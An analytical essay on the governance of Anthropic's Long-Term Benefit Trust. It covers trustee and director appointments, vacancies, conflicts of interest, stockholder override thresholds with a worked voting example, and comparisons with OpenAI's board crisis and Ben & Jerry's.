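A vacancy would be less worrying if the trustees could fill it as soon as they saw a dispute coming. The certificate's notice rules might give them some warning of a sale or a model transfer. For other disputes, they would need to hear about the problem in time and have a candidate ready to join at once. They took a long time to fill their earlier seats, so it would be risky to rely on them to act that quickly.

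It is unclear whether the trustees have filled Kreps's seat since then. On 27 October 2026, KSL reported board roles for Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, but no fourth Trust director. In November, Stokel-Walker wrote that the Trust had four seats but didn't name who held them. If Kreps's seat was still vacant when Anthropic closed its share sale on 20 November, it had been vacant for six months. The tie-break rule may also have changed, because loops expected Anthropic to amend its certificate again just before the sale closed.

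### Business experience or AI safety

Critics complained early on about the pace of appointments. In the 2024 discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, one complaint was that the trustees had not replaced two colleagues who had left or filled a departing director's seat. Kingston returned to the subject in 2026, after Kreps had resigned. He asked whether the Trust elected a majority of the board and answered "Kinda". He also found it strange that Anthropic still linked to a description of the Trust that said its majority was still to come.

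A more serious complaint is about the backgrounds of the directors the trustees have chosen. Kreps and Narasimhan were running large companies when they joined the board, and Hastings had built one. Liddell had experience in government. None of the four is known mainly for work on keeping powerful AI under control. Kingston quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, another commentator on the forum, who wrote that it would be "maybe quite concerning" if the trustees with expertise in AI safety had left without similar replacements while the Trust appointed directors from other fields.

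Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reached a similar conclusion from the company's filing. He thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The membership of the board's safety and risk committee supports this description. According to KSL, its members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell. If Anthropic's researchers disagreed about whether a model could deceive its testers, these two would probably have to rely on others to explain the evidence.

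The OpenAI board's failure is one argument for choosing directors who have led large organisations. Sutskever and Toner both knew a great deal about AI, but the board still made mistakes when it dismissed Altman. People who have run large organisations are more likely to know how to investigate a senior colleague and line up a successor, and they would probably expect employees to demand an explanation.

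Narasimhan's experience is also more relevant to Anthropic than his job title suggests. When he joined, Anthropic noted that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. A drug company has to show regulators that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, even though it can lose a great deal of money while it waits for trial results. Daniela Amodei argued that Anthropic thought every day about getting powerful technology to people safely and at scale, and that Narasimhan had done this for years. However, drug companies need an outside regulator's approval, while Anthropic mostly decides for itself whether a product is safe enough to release, and we can't tell from Narasimhan's record how he would act in that situation.

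The trustees may also see their task differently from the critics. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, described its role as appointing directors who will make sure Anthropic "responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders and its public benefit mission". On that view, a Trust director should be good at weighing safety against other interests but need not be a safety specialist. This fits the duties Trust directors owe to stockholders. It also means the Trust's four directors will not necessarily favor caution when they vote.

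Both sides have a point, because business experience and technical expertise solve different problems. OpenAI's directors might have avoided several mistakes if they had known more about running a company. But directors also have to recognize when to challenge a company's decisions. Those without technical knowledge depend more on the company's staff, and so on the chief executive who manages them. That dependence was already a weakness at OpenAI. Four seats leave room for both kinds of director, so the trustees could have answered much of this criticism by giving Kreps's seat to a specialist in AI safety.

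Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, have chosen directors rather similar to those who joined OpenAI's board after its crisis, which also raises a question about what the Trust adds. Perhaps such people make good directors whoever appoints them. If so, a Trust director differs from an ordinary independent director mainly in who can remove them, and there is no public record of the trustees removing anyone.

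### One step away from the board

OpenAI's directors could remove one another, which made the board's membership fragile. Anthropic's structure partly protects against this because the trustees, who are separate from the board, hold the power to remove a Trust director. An executive who dislikes a Trust director therefore cannot remove that person by gathering enough board votes.

The distance between the trustees and the board also makes it harder to force a change of board by wearing down the directors. At OpenAI, the directors under pressure had the power to appoint a new board, and they ended the crisis by doing so. If Trust directors resigned under similar pressure, the trustees would choose their successors. Anyone who wanted a friendlier board would have to win over the trustees as well, or find enough votes for the stockholder override. The trustees might also give in, but they have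 no shares in Anthropic and do not work there.

But this protection weakens the trustees' control. If one Trust director sided with the three directors whom the founders can elect, the other three Trust directors would lose the vote four to three. OpenAI's board faltered in much the same way when Sutskever changed his mind. The trustees could remove the director, but that alone would leave the board tied at three to three, and under the rule that loops found, the chief executive could break the tie. To regain a majority during a crisis as short as OpenAI's, which lasted five days, the trustees would need a replacement almost immediately, but the Trust left Kreps's seat empty for at least four and a half months.

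That vacancy gave Anthropic the same problem as OpenAI, whose board had also shrunk to six people and could have split evenly. Anthropic had given people outside the board the job of filling seats, but they can delay a decision just as directors can. Anthropic's position was worse in one respect, because its chief executive could break many ties.

The Trust may also be more than one step removed from the decisions that matter most, because managers prepare the models for release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for deferring to the board on questions such as releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. If a release never comes before the board, a director elected by the Trust cannot vote against it, though directors can still influence the decision by questioning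 or replacing the chief executive.

Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Choosing directors is a similar gamble, because the trustees have to judge in advance how someone will behave under pressure from colleagues, customers and investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post from May 2024, cited OpenAI's experience to warn that real power in an AI company may not match what is on paper. Anthropic's documents give the trustees more secure control over board seats than OpenAI's directors had over their own. To benefit from that control, the trustees have to keep the seats full and know before a crisis whom they would appoint next.

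## Who the trustees are and how they are chosen

Nine people have served as trustees since 2023, and only one of the original five remains. The trustees choose most of Anthropic's board members and their own successors.

### How someone becomes a trustee

Anthropic chose the first five trustees itself, before the Trust had elected any directors. According to Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the board looked for thoughtful people of strong character who understood where AI was heading and what it might do to society. Time credits Anthropic's executives with the choice. Both accounts can be true, because the Amodeis were executives as well as directors.

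The trustees now elect new trustees. Each term lasts one year, but a trustee can serve again, and three of the original five stayed for more than two years. Morley and colleagues compare the method to the way a nonprofit hospital's directors appoint their successors. They explain that short terms make the trustees re-evaluate one another often. One-year terms are common on boards, but in a group this small they also give each trustee a reason to stay on good terms with the others, since someone who irritates two colleagues could lose the seat within months.

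Before they appoint anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Morley and colleagues do not describe this as a veto, but the trustees have to work with the same executives afterwards and would probably find it hard to appoint someone Dario Amodei had just objected to. Candidates may also meet the executives. When Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, was joining the Trust, he said that talking to Dario and Daniela Amodei and the Trust's team had convinced him that the company took AI's dangers seriously. A careful candidate would want those conversations, but they also let the executives assess the candidate.

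On 7 October 2026, loops noted that the trust agreement was not public and could contain further conditions on who may serve. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Anthropic had still not disclosed the provisions that govern the Trust.

### What "financially disinterested" rules out

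Anthropic calls its trustees "financially disinterested". It explained the phrase most fully when it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Trustees, it said, hold no equity in the company, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service.

This rule removes a large financial temptation. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who owned one ten-thousandth of the company would have had more than $96 million at stake, and could hardly have judged impartially whether the board needed directors willing to delay a profitable model.

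Trustees could still have other financial interests. A fixed fee doesn't rise with Anthropic's profits, but a generous one would give a trustee a reason to keep the seat. In the Bernanke announcement, Anthropic did not say how much trustees earn or whether they may own shares in Google or Amazon, which have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

A trustee's employer could benefit as well. Shah, the Trust's chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, both of which are nonprofits. Kahn reported in October 2026 that Anthropic planned to set aside 5% of its stock for a Public Benefit Fund, whose recipients would include charities. If the fund gave money to a trustee's organisation, the trustee would still own no equity but would have an obvious reason to be grateful. The same problem could arise if a donor to that organisation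 also owned part of Anthropic. There is no evidence that the fund has made such a grant, but the published definition would allow it.

The newest trustee, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, helped obtain access to Claude for people at Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences while he was the faculty's senior adviser on generative AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He left that job shortly before he joined the Trust but stayed on the faculty's AI committee. His successor as adviser had just spent a year on leave working with Anthropic.

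The more obvious conflict is Harvard's, because a member of its AI committee now helps oversee one of its suppliers. The milder worry for the Trust is that people who already use and like Anthropic's products are easier to recruit than people who doubt the company, and a rule about money doesn't correct for that.

Such a rule also cannot prevent trustees from becoming friends with people at the company. The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders as well as choosing directors, and Anthropic said that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research. Working with the staff should teach a trustee a good deal about the company, but it could also make replacing a director the staff admire more awkward.

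### Nine trustees in three years

The table gives each trustee's main job at the time of appointment.

| Trustee | Main job when appointed | Joined | Left | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving in October 2026 | |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation | 2023 | December 2023 | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
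| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit | 2023 | April 2024 | A job at the US government's AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action, a development nonprofit | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving in October 2026 | |
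| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 | A job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution | July 2026 | Still serving in October 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics and astronomy, Harvard University | October 2026 | Still serving in October 2026 | |

The Trust has five seats, but all five were filled for only about three months after Anthropic announced it in September 2023. Stubbs joined as the fourth trustee on 21 October 2026, leaving one seat empty. The Trust had only three trustees for about 22 of the 30 months before he joined (April 2024 to June 2025, January to July 2026, and August to October 2026).

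If the trustees decide by simple majority, two can outvote the third when there are only three. Kreps, Liddell and Narasimhan all joined Anthropic's board while the Trust had three members, so two people may have been enough to decide who got those seats. Because trustees elect new trustees, those serving when the Trust has few members can also shape it for years.

Most of the departures look ordinary. According to an Anthropic statement reproduced in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Matheny left to pre-empt conflicts of interest and Christiano left to join the government. Both cases suggest that the Trust has to compete with governments and research organisations for people who know enough about AI to make good trustees.

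When Bahl and Robinson left, Anthropic (2026) said only that they had concluded their terms. Both praised the company, and Robinson was glad that it remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". Their praise is weak evidence of how the Trust worked, since a company is unlikely to publish criticism from departing trustees in its own announcement.

Shah is the only trustee who has served throughout. In October 2026, two of the other three had been trustees for less than four months, so most of the trustees' first-hand knowledge of the Trust's early decisions was his. This continuity is useful, but it makes the Trust depend heavily on one person.

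### Whether any trustee is an expert in AI safety

In 2023 Anthropic listed the trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, in that order. Christiano was the trustee who best fitted the first field, having founded an organisation that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Since he left in April 2024, no trustee has been a specialist in technical AI safety.

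Anthropic kept the same list in its S-1 but wrote that the Trust "is intended to operate" as a body with this expertise. It had been more candid three months earlier in its announcement about Bernanke, where it left out AI safety and described the trustees' combined experience as "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics".

Cuéllar knew AI policy well, having co-led California's working group on the most advanced AI models, but he left the Trust within weeks of Bernanke's arrival.

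Stubbs has the strongest technical background of the current four. He was on one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. He has also written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when a model can answer the same question differently each time. He could presumably spot weak statistics in a safety report. But researchers also have to work out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being watched, and a career in cosmology does little to prepare him for that.

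Anthropic's defence is that AI will affect far more than technology. When it appointed Cuéllar, Shah argued that the Trust needed people who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between countries. Trustees also choose directors rather than approve models, and Bernanke's eight years running a central bank may be more useful for that than a list of research papers. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) called him "a rare institutional heavyweight" for a structure that critics still question. His fame probably makes him more independent, because a Nobel laureate has little to lose if Anthropic's executives come to dislike him.

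This defends most of the appointments well, but it only weakly justifies having no safety specialist. The Trust directors are not safety specialists either, and trustees without that expertise can do little to make up for the directors' lack of it. The membership record supports Mowshowitz's view that the Trust is a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

### The trustee who went to work for Anthropic

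Cuéllar became a trustee on 21 January 2026. He was a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had served in three US presidential administrations and chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a large grant-maker. On 4 August, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer. According to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026), he would manage relations with the US government and other countries and report to Daniela Amodei.

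Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. The Trust elected Narasimhan to that board and gained its majority there while Cuéllar was one of only three trustees. Cuéllar now works for Amodei, so he probably helped choose people who oversee his own boss.

His move shows that a trustee can have no financial stake in Anthropic one week and be on its payroll the next. If the Trust requires former trustees to wait before taking a job at the company, that rule did not stop him. The possibility of a job could also influence trustees who never get one, because anyone who wants to work at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy the people who do the hiring. The definition of "financially disinterested" does not cover a salary that a trustee only hopes for. Executives could also use a job offer to remove a trustee they found troublesome, although there is no sign that this happened here.

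There is no evidence that Cuéllar did the company any favours as a trustee. When he joined, he was planning to leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme, which suggests he did not see the Trust as a route to a job at Anthropic. The company also had good reasons to want him, because his experience of government could help it with two problems. According to Dastin, the Pentagon had blacklisted its technology, and the Trump administration had temporarily banned it from selling its best models to foreigners. Cuéllar also gave up his seat on the Trust rather than try to hold both positions.

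Neither he nor Anthropic has disclosed the crucial fact of when they began to discuss the job. If the talks began in late July, he may have had no important decision left to make as a trustee. If they began in the spring, they overlapped with the choice of Bernanke and the search for someone to take Kreps's seat on the board, and he should have stayed out of both. Anthropic declined to make him available for an interview with Dastin.

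Cuéllar is only one of the five trustees who have left, so his case does not establish a pattern. It is better evidence about the rules than about him, and it shows a gap that a simple waiting period would have closed.

### Should trustees choose their own successors?

Anthropic has never set out its case for self-appointing trustees step by step, but the argument seems to go like this:

1. People tend to please whoever can reappoint or dismiss them.
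2. The Trust is worth having only if its members will sometimes support directors who give up profit to protect the public.
3. Investors, and executives who own shares, lose money when that happens, so they should not choose the trustees.
4. Nobody else is in a good position to choose them.
5. The trustees should therefore choose their own successors.

Anthropic relied on something like the first premise in 2023, when it argued that directors put stockholders first because stockholders elect, remove and sue them. The premise seems true, but it also counts against the conclusion, because trustees who reappoint one another every year have a reason to please one another, and no outsider can vote them out if they become lazy or too fond of the company.

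I expect few people to reject the second premise unless they think the Trust should not exist. The third is also fairly strong. If investors chose the trustees, the Trust would add little to an ordinary board, because investors already know how to elect directors. However, Anthropic has not fully followed this premise, because its chief executive has a right to be consulted on every new trustee.

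The fourth premise is the weakest. A scientific academy, a group of universities or a court could choose one or two of the trustees. Each would bring problems, and a government would bring the most, because an administration that had blacklisted Anthropic's technology could use a seat to pressure the company. These problems are reasons to limit an outsider to a seat or two, but they do not show that the trustees must fill all five seats themselves.

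Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told Time that he thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, but he called such structures "extremely illegitimate" as a way to govern human-level AI. He thinks governments have to do that through binding rules. He may well be right, but until governments write those rules, someone still has to choose Anthropic's directors.

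The trustees are somewhat accountable to stockholders, who have the override. Some large, long-standing stockholders can also go to court to enforce the Trust's terms. So the outsiders with the most power over the trustees are investors, whom the third premise was meant to exclude. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the Trust is independent only if the board and stockholders have little power over it, or use what they have with great restraint, and the trustees know this. Trustees who expected investors to overrule them might give way before any vote.

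### What Anthropic changed and what it could still change

OpenAI's directors also appointed one another. In November 2023, half of them worked for the company, and Altman, as a director, could vote on who joined. Anthropic removed the worst feature of that arrangement, which was that company employees could vote on new members. No trustee works for Anthropic, and its chief executive can only give an opinion on a candidate.

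Anthropic did not remove the other causes of OpenAI's fragile board membership. Both the trust and OpenAI's board left seats empty, which gave each remaining member more power. A trustee who criticised Anthropic in print, as Toner criticised OpenAI, would need the support of colleagues to stay for another year. Trustees under pressure could also elect people acceptable to the company's investors, as OpenAI's directors eventually did.

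The easiest way to make the trustees more independent is to bar them from working for Anthropic for a year or two after they leave. Some good candidates might refuse to serve on those terms, but anyone who cares that much about a future job at Anthropic is a doubtful choice anyway. Anthropic could also publish what it pays the trustees and any grants or contracts that link their employers to the company or its Public Benefit Fund.

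A single term of four or five years would free trustees from having to please their colleagues. It would also keep a poor trustee in place longer, so the Trust would need a way to remove someone for serious misconduct. Staggering the terms would keep the Trust from losing several experienced members at once, as it did in January 2026.

The trust agreement could set a deadline of perhaps three months for filling an empty seat, after which an outside body would make the appointment. This would give the trustees a strong reason to act in time and the public some protection if they did not. The first seat filled this way should go to a specialist in AI safety. Such a person may be hard to find because many of the best researchers work for Anthropic or its competitors, but the trustees have had since April 2024 to look.

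## How stockholders can override the Trust

The trustees choose their own successors, but a large enough majority of stockholders can change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this power a "failsafe". Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" and write that stockholders can use it to remove the Trust directors as well as to end the Trust. How many stockholders have to agree, and who they are, determines whether this power makes the Trust weak or merely accountable.

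### The votes needed before the listing

In 2023 Anthropic disclosed only that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders (majorities well above half) could act without the trustees. A year later the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman found the thresholds in the certificate of incorporation and quoted the whole clause in his post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

The clause let stockholders approve the change either in a combined vote or with separate approval from each of three groups: the founders, the investors who held Series A preferred stock, and the investors who held the rest of the voting preferred stock. Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which normally entitles them to get their money back before common stockholders receive anything if the company is sold.

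| Route | Whose votes | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes together | Every share with a general vote | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| Separate groups, all of which must approve | Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| | Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |

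The thresholds rose one year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. The directors therefore brought both changes forward when they determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. The tougher thresholds could otherwise have waited until May 2028. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic would need a firmer commitment as its technology grew more powerful. For Series A investors, however, the threshold fell slightly, from more than half of their shares to exactly half, which looks more like loose drafting than policy.

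The percentages apply to all outstanding votes, not just those cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The count excludes non-voting preferred stock. It also excludes the Trust's own Class T stock, so the trustees could not vote against an override.

Stockholders could not amend the certificate alone, because 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five, also had to approve. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to vote against the Trust, and the trustees could remove a director who seemed likely to do so. On a board of seven, six directors would have to approve, including at least three elected by the Trust.

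This was strong protection only if the trustees filled their seats. Until Hastings joined in 2025, the board had four members, and only Kreps came from the Trust. If the rule counted directors in office, the other three made up exactly 75%.

### Where the override is written down

Anthropic's description of stockholders acting without the trustees hardly matches an amendment that needs the support of Trust directors. Stein-Perlman noticed the mismatch and suspected that Anthropic was describing the trust agreement, the contract that governs the Trust. After reading the September 2026 certificate, which has no provision for stockholders to override the Trust, loops reached the same view. The certificate does allow the Class T share to be converted into ordinary common stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and a supermajority of several classes of stock.

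Anthropic may have deleted an override from the certificate between 2024 and 2026, but it is at least as likely that the certificate never contained a complete one. In 2024 Stein-Perlman read the same conversion clause to mean that the Class T stock would last until the Trust chose to give it up, and that Anthropic could not disempower the Trust before then. He thought this reading "seems crazy" and assumed he had misunderstood something. Two years later, loops read the clause in much the same way.

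Stockholders could get around that protection through the trust agreement, which governs the people who hold the share. If the agreement lets a supermajority of stockholders replace the trustees, the new trustees could remove the Trust directors without anyone amending the certificate. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust agreement, the certificate and the related contracts all used one "harmonized" set of procedures for major changes. Their list includes a supermajority of stockholders acting alone and doesn't mention a board vote. The thresholds in the table therefore probably applied to the trust agreement too, but this is an inference, because Anthropic had not published the agreement when loops wrote.

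### A worked example

A hypothetical company with 1,000 shares illustrates the thresholds. Each share has one vote unless its class has none. Anthropic's founders had no extra voting power before the listing either. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never had any.

| Holder | Shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|
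| Seven founders, 20 shares each | 140 | 140 |
| Employees with voting common stock | 100 | 100 |
| Two Series A funds, 50 shares each | 100 | 100 |
| Eight later venture funds, 45 shares each | 360 | 360 |
| Cloud company A | 170 | 0 |
| Cloud company B | 130 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 |

If all votes are counted together, ending the trust takes 85% of 700, or 595 votes, so any group with 106 votes can block it. The founders have 140, so the investors cannot succeed if the founders vote together. Neither the employees nor the Series A funds can block the change alone, but they could do so together. Three of the later funds could also block it together.

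Under the earlier threshold of 75%, the opponents needed only 525 votes, so they could have won by 560 to 140 with every founder against them. The increase to 85% therefore gave the founders of this company a veto over that route.

The separate-group route needs far fewer votes. Six of the seven founders, one of the two Series A funds and six of the eight later funds would be enough. Together they hold 440 votes, or 63% of the total, and no employee has to agree. Before November 2025, this route would have taken four founders, both Series A funds and five later funds, or 405 votes. The thresholds for two of the groups rose substantially, but the number of votes needed in this example rose by only 35.

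The separate-group route is also easier for a few founders to block, because any two of them hold more than a quarter of the founders' stock, which is enough. This part of the example probably resembles Anthropic quite closely, since its co-founders each owned about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

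If the two cloud companies could vote, there would be 1,000 votes, and the opponents would need 850. Company A could block the change alone with its 170 votes. The founders no longer could, because everyone else would have 860. Taking votes away from the cloud companies therefore makes the founders more powerful. It also lets people who own less of the company end the trust, since 595 votes come from 59.5% of all the shares, and the 440 votes on the other route come from only 44%.

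### Why Amazon and Google cannot vote on it

At the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, all in nonvoting Class N shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Amazon also holds notes that it could exchange for more shares. Exchanging them all would raise its stake to 23.6%, but the terms allow exchanges only while its stake is at or below 12%.

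Amazon's 1.94 billion shares imply that Anthropic had about 13.3 billion in total. The co-founders held roughly 1.7 billion, or nearly 13%, too few to block an 85% vote if every share counted. Excluding Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares raises the founders' portion to about 17.5%, which is enough. This rough estimate still includes other non-voting shares and the new shares Anthropic had just sold, both of which make the founders' position before the listing look weaker than it was.

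Votes can also be more concentrated than ownership. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. Class N shares generally become voting shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so Amazon and Google could create new voters by selling. In the invented company, the founders would lose their veto over the 85% route if both cloud companies sold all their shares to independent funds. At Anthropic, the founders' share, introduced with the listing, has since changed the balance of votes again.

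### Whether the Trust can defy its stockholders

Before he saw the certificate, Stein-Perlman argued on his blog, AI Lab Watch, that the Trust might be powerless. If a few investors hold most of the votes, they may easily reach a supermajority. Trustees who know this may avoid provoking them, so the override can restrain the Trust even if nobody uses it. An outsider who sees no conflict cannot tell whether the trustees agree with the investors or have given up. Stein-Perlman concluded that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

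He thought some other group should perhaps be able to intervene if the trustees did something illegitimate, and he did not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible. He also became less worried after reading the certificate, and tentatively thought its thresholds were reasonable.

One of his worries was that Amazon and Google might supply much of the supermajority, but they cannot, because their shares carry no votes. His broader argument depends on who owns the voting shares. The 85% threshold protects the Trust only if more than 15% of the votes belong to people who will not support an override. In the invented company, the founders and the venture funds together have 600 votes, five more than they need. They number only 17, so if they agreed, they could probably arrange an override quickly.

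If the same 700 votes were spread among thousands of small investors, an override would be almost impossible, because many of them would never return a ballot and every missing vote counts against the change. Dispersed ownership can therefore protect trustees even when most of the stockholders who vote want to remove them.

Concentrated votes can also protect the Trust if the people who hold them support it. On the rough figures above, Anthropic's founders together could have blocked the 85% route before the listing, and any two of them could have blocked the other route. Investors alone probably could not have ended the Trust, so the trustees had more reason to fear an alliance between investors and founders.

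The Trust is therefore safest when the founders agree with it. If investors want to release a new model quickly and the founders want more safety tests, the trustees can support the founders without worrying much about the override. But suppose a competitor is about to launch a similar model, so the founders also want a quick release, and only the Trust directors object. That is when the public most needs an independent check and when stockholders can most easily remove it. Stein-Perlman's argument seems too strong if "stockholders" means outside investors, but it is hard to answer if the word includes the founders.

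Even a united group of stockholders would hesitate to abolish the Trust over a delay of a few weeks. Anthropic has promoted the Trust as evidence that it takes safety seriously, so abolishing it would be embarrassing and might drive away some employees. But the profit lost from an indefinite halt to the company's best product could easily outweigh the embarrassment. The trustees probably have room for modest interventions, but Anthropic designed the Trust for extreme events, when stockholders would have the most to gain from an override.

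### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter worry more about self-appointed guardians whom nobody can override, because such guardians may harm both the investors and the mission. They call this "double trouble", and their fullest example is Ben & Jerry's.

According to Fried and Reiter, Ben & Jerry's had an 11-seat board after its sale to Unilever in 2000. Unilever filled two of the seats, one of them with the chief executive, whom it also appointed. The other nine directors elected one another, and only a majority of those nine could have one of them removed. Unilever controlled finance and operations. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the essential integrity of the brand, and it could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways the board reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand.

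This division of power was likely to cause arguments, because a decision about where to sell ice cream can involve both operations and values. The directors say that in 2008 they objected to closing a factory in Vermont, and that Unilever kept it open. At times they considered suing Unilever.

The dispute that became public in 2021 concerned the Israeli producer, Avi Zinger. His licence, which he had held since the late 1980s, covered Israel and territories it controlled beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Three months later, an amended licence dropped the territories, but Zinger kept selling in them. He apparently had little choice, since Israeli law does not let a company refuse to sell in particular places.

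In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel through "a different arrangement". The directors had not wanted that promise in the announcement, so they sent their own statement to NBC.

Several US states sold their Unilever securities, some customers boycotted the company, and an activist investor got involved. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and its chief executive resigned. In 2022 Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's directors and let Zinger keep selling permanently. It spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025, which ended its own exposure to the board's decisions.

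The case is good evidence that guardians can cost investors money, though a falling share price and a resignation may have several causes. The directors also damaged their own mission, but less than it first appears, because Zinger was already selling in the territories before the directors acted. They wanted to stop those sales and instead lost the chance to end his licence later.

Another possible explanation for the failure is that the directors had enough power to start a fight with Unilever but not to win it, and the two sides had no agreed way to settle a serious dispute. Clearer limits on the board's powers might have helped as much as a power to dismiss the directors. Fried and Reiter would answer that the limits already existed. The company's founding documents described its mission as "nonpartisan" and required any change to be consistent with its history, which mostly concerned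 matters such as sustainable farming and philanthropy. In their view, the directors went beyond those limits. This is a fair point, but they may not be neutral, because Fried disclosed that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration over one of the conflicts the paper covers.

### Weighing a sample of three

Fried and Reiter found three companies in which self-appointed guardians could override investors whose interests sharply conflicted with the mission. The arrangement broke down at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, where investors had no way to remove the guardians, but it has not broken down at Anthropic, where investors can override them.

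Two failures out of two is striking but weak statistical evidence. If such arrangements failed only half the time, the first two would both fail a quarter of the time. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well at other companies, even indefinitely.

Their choice of companies also affects the result. They exclude the chocolate maker Hershey, which a trust controls, and the drug company Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls. Both companies have outside investors, but they are excluded because the missions of the trust and the foundation fit well with investors' interests. The distinction is sensible but easier to draw in hindsight, because almost any mission would appear to fit well with profits after decades without a public fight. Someone who studied Ben & Jerry's in 2015 might have excluded it for the same reason.

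Anthropic's record so far provides little evidence about the override. On 3 May 2026, the date of Fried and Reiter's paper, the Trust directors had formed a majority of the board for only 19 days. That is too short a time to show that the threat of removal makes the trustees use their control wisely.

The case for the override therefore rests mainly on Fried and Reiter's reasoning about incentives. They expect trustees who know that investors can remove them to be less inclined to take a reckless step, such as destroying the company to protect it from misuse. If trustees take such a step anyway, stockholders can end the Trust before the damage spreads. Both effects make it safer to invest in a company with guardians, and Fried and Reiter predict that any future company that appoints them will copy Anthropic. On this view, companies would often not set up a trust without an override.

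Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch would "substantially degrade guardians' ability to protect society", so the trustees become more likely to do too little. They agree with Stein-Perlman that the override makes trustees cautious about upsetting investors, but disagree about whether an unnecessary intervention or a failure to intervene is more worrying.

The answer depends partly on what the intervention would achieve. If Anthropic had a dangerous model and no competitor could build one like it for a year, failing to hold it back could be far worse than losing some profit. If three competitors were about to release similar models, the public would gain much less from Anthropic's restraint. Fried and Reiter stress this second possibility, since they expect companies without guardians to rush into the opportunities that a company with guardians gives up.

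Stockholders can use the override whether the trustees' intervention is wise or foolish. They would bear most of the cost of a delay, while the public would bear much of the harm from a release that went wrong. If a justified delay and an unjustified one cost the same, stockholders have a similar financial reason to overrule both. They may still accept the justified one, especially if they fear a disaster that would ruin the company, but the trustees would then be relying on the stockholders' judgement rather than on any protection in the rules.

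### Giving investors a lawful way to object

An override like Anthropic's would have given OpenAI's investors an alternative to lobbying in private or, in Microsoft's case, offering to hire the whole staff. If their stakes had carried votes, Microsoft, the other investors and the employees could probably have reached 85% and replaced the board. OpenAI did not adopt such an override when it restructured in 2025, and Fried and Reiter think the same risk remains.

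Anthropic's design is better than OpenAI's on this point, at least for investors who can vote. With a known threshold, both sides can tell when an objection has succeeded, and a small group of angry investors can't claim to speak for everyone.

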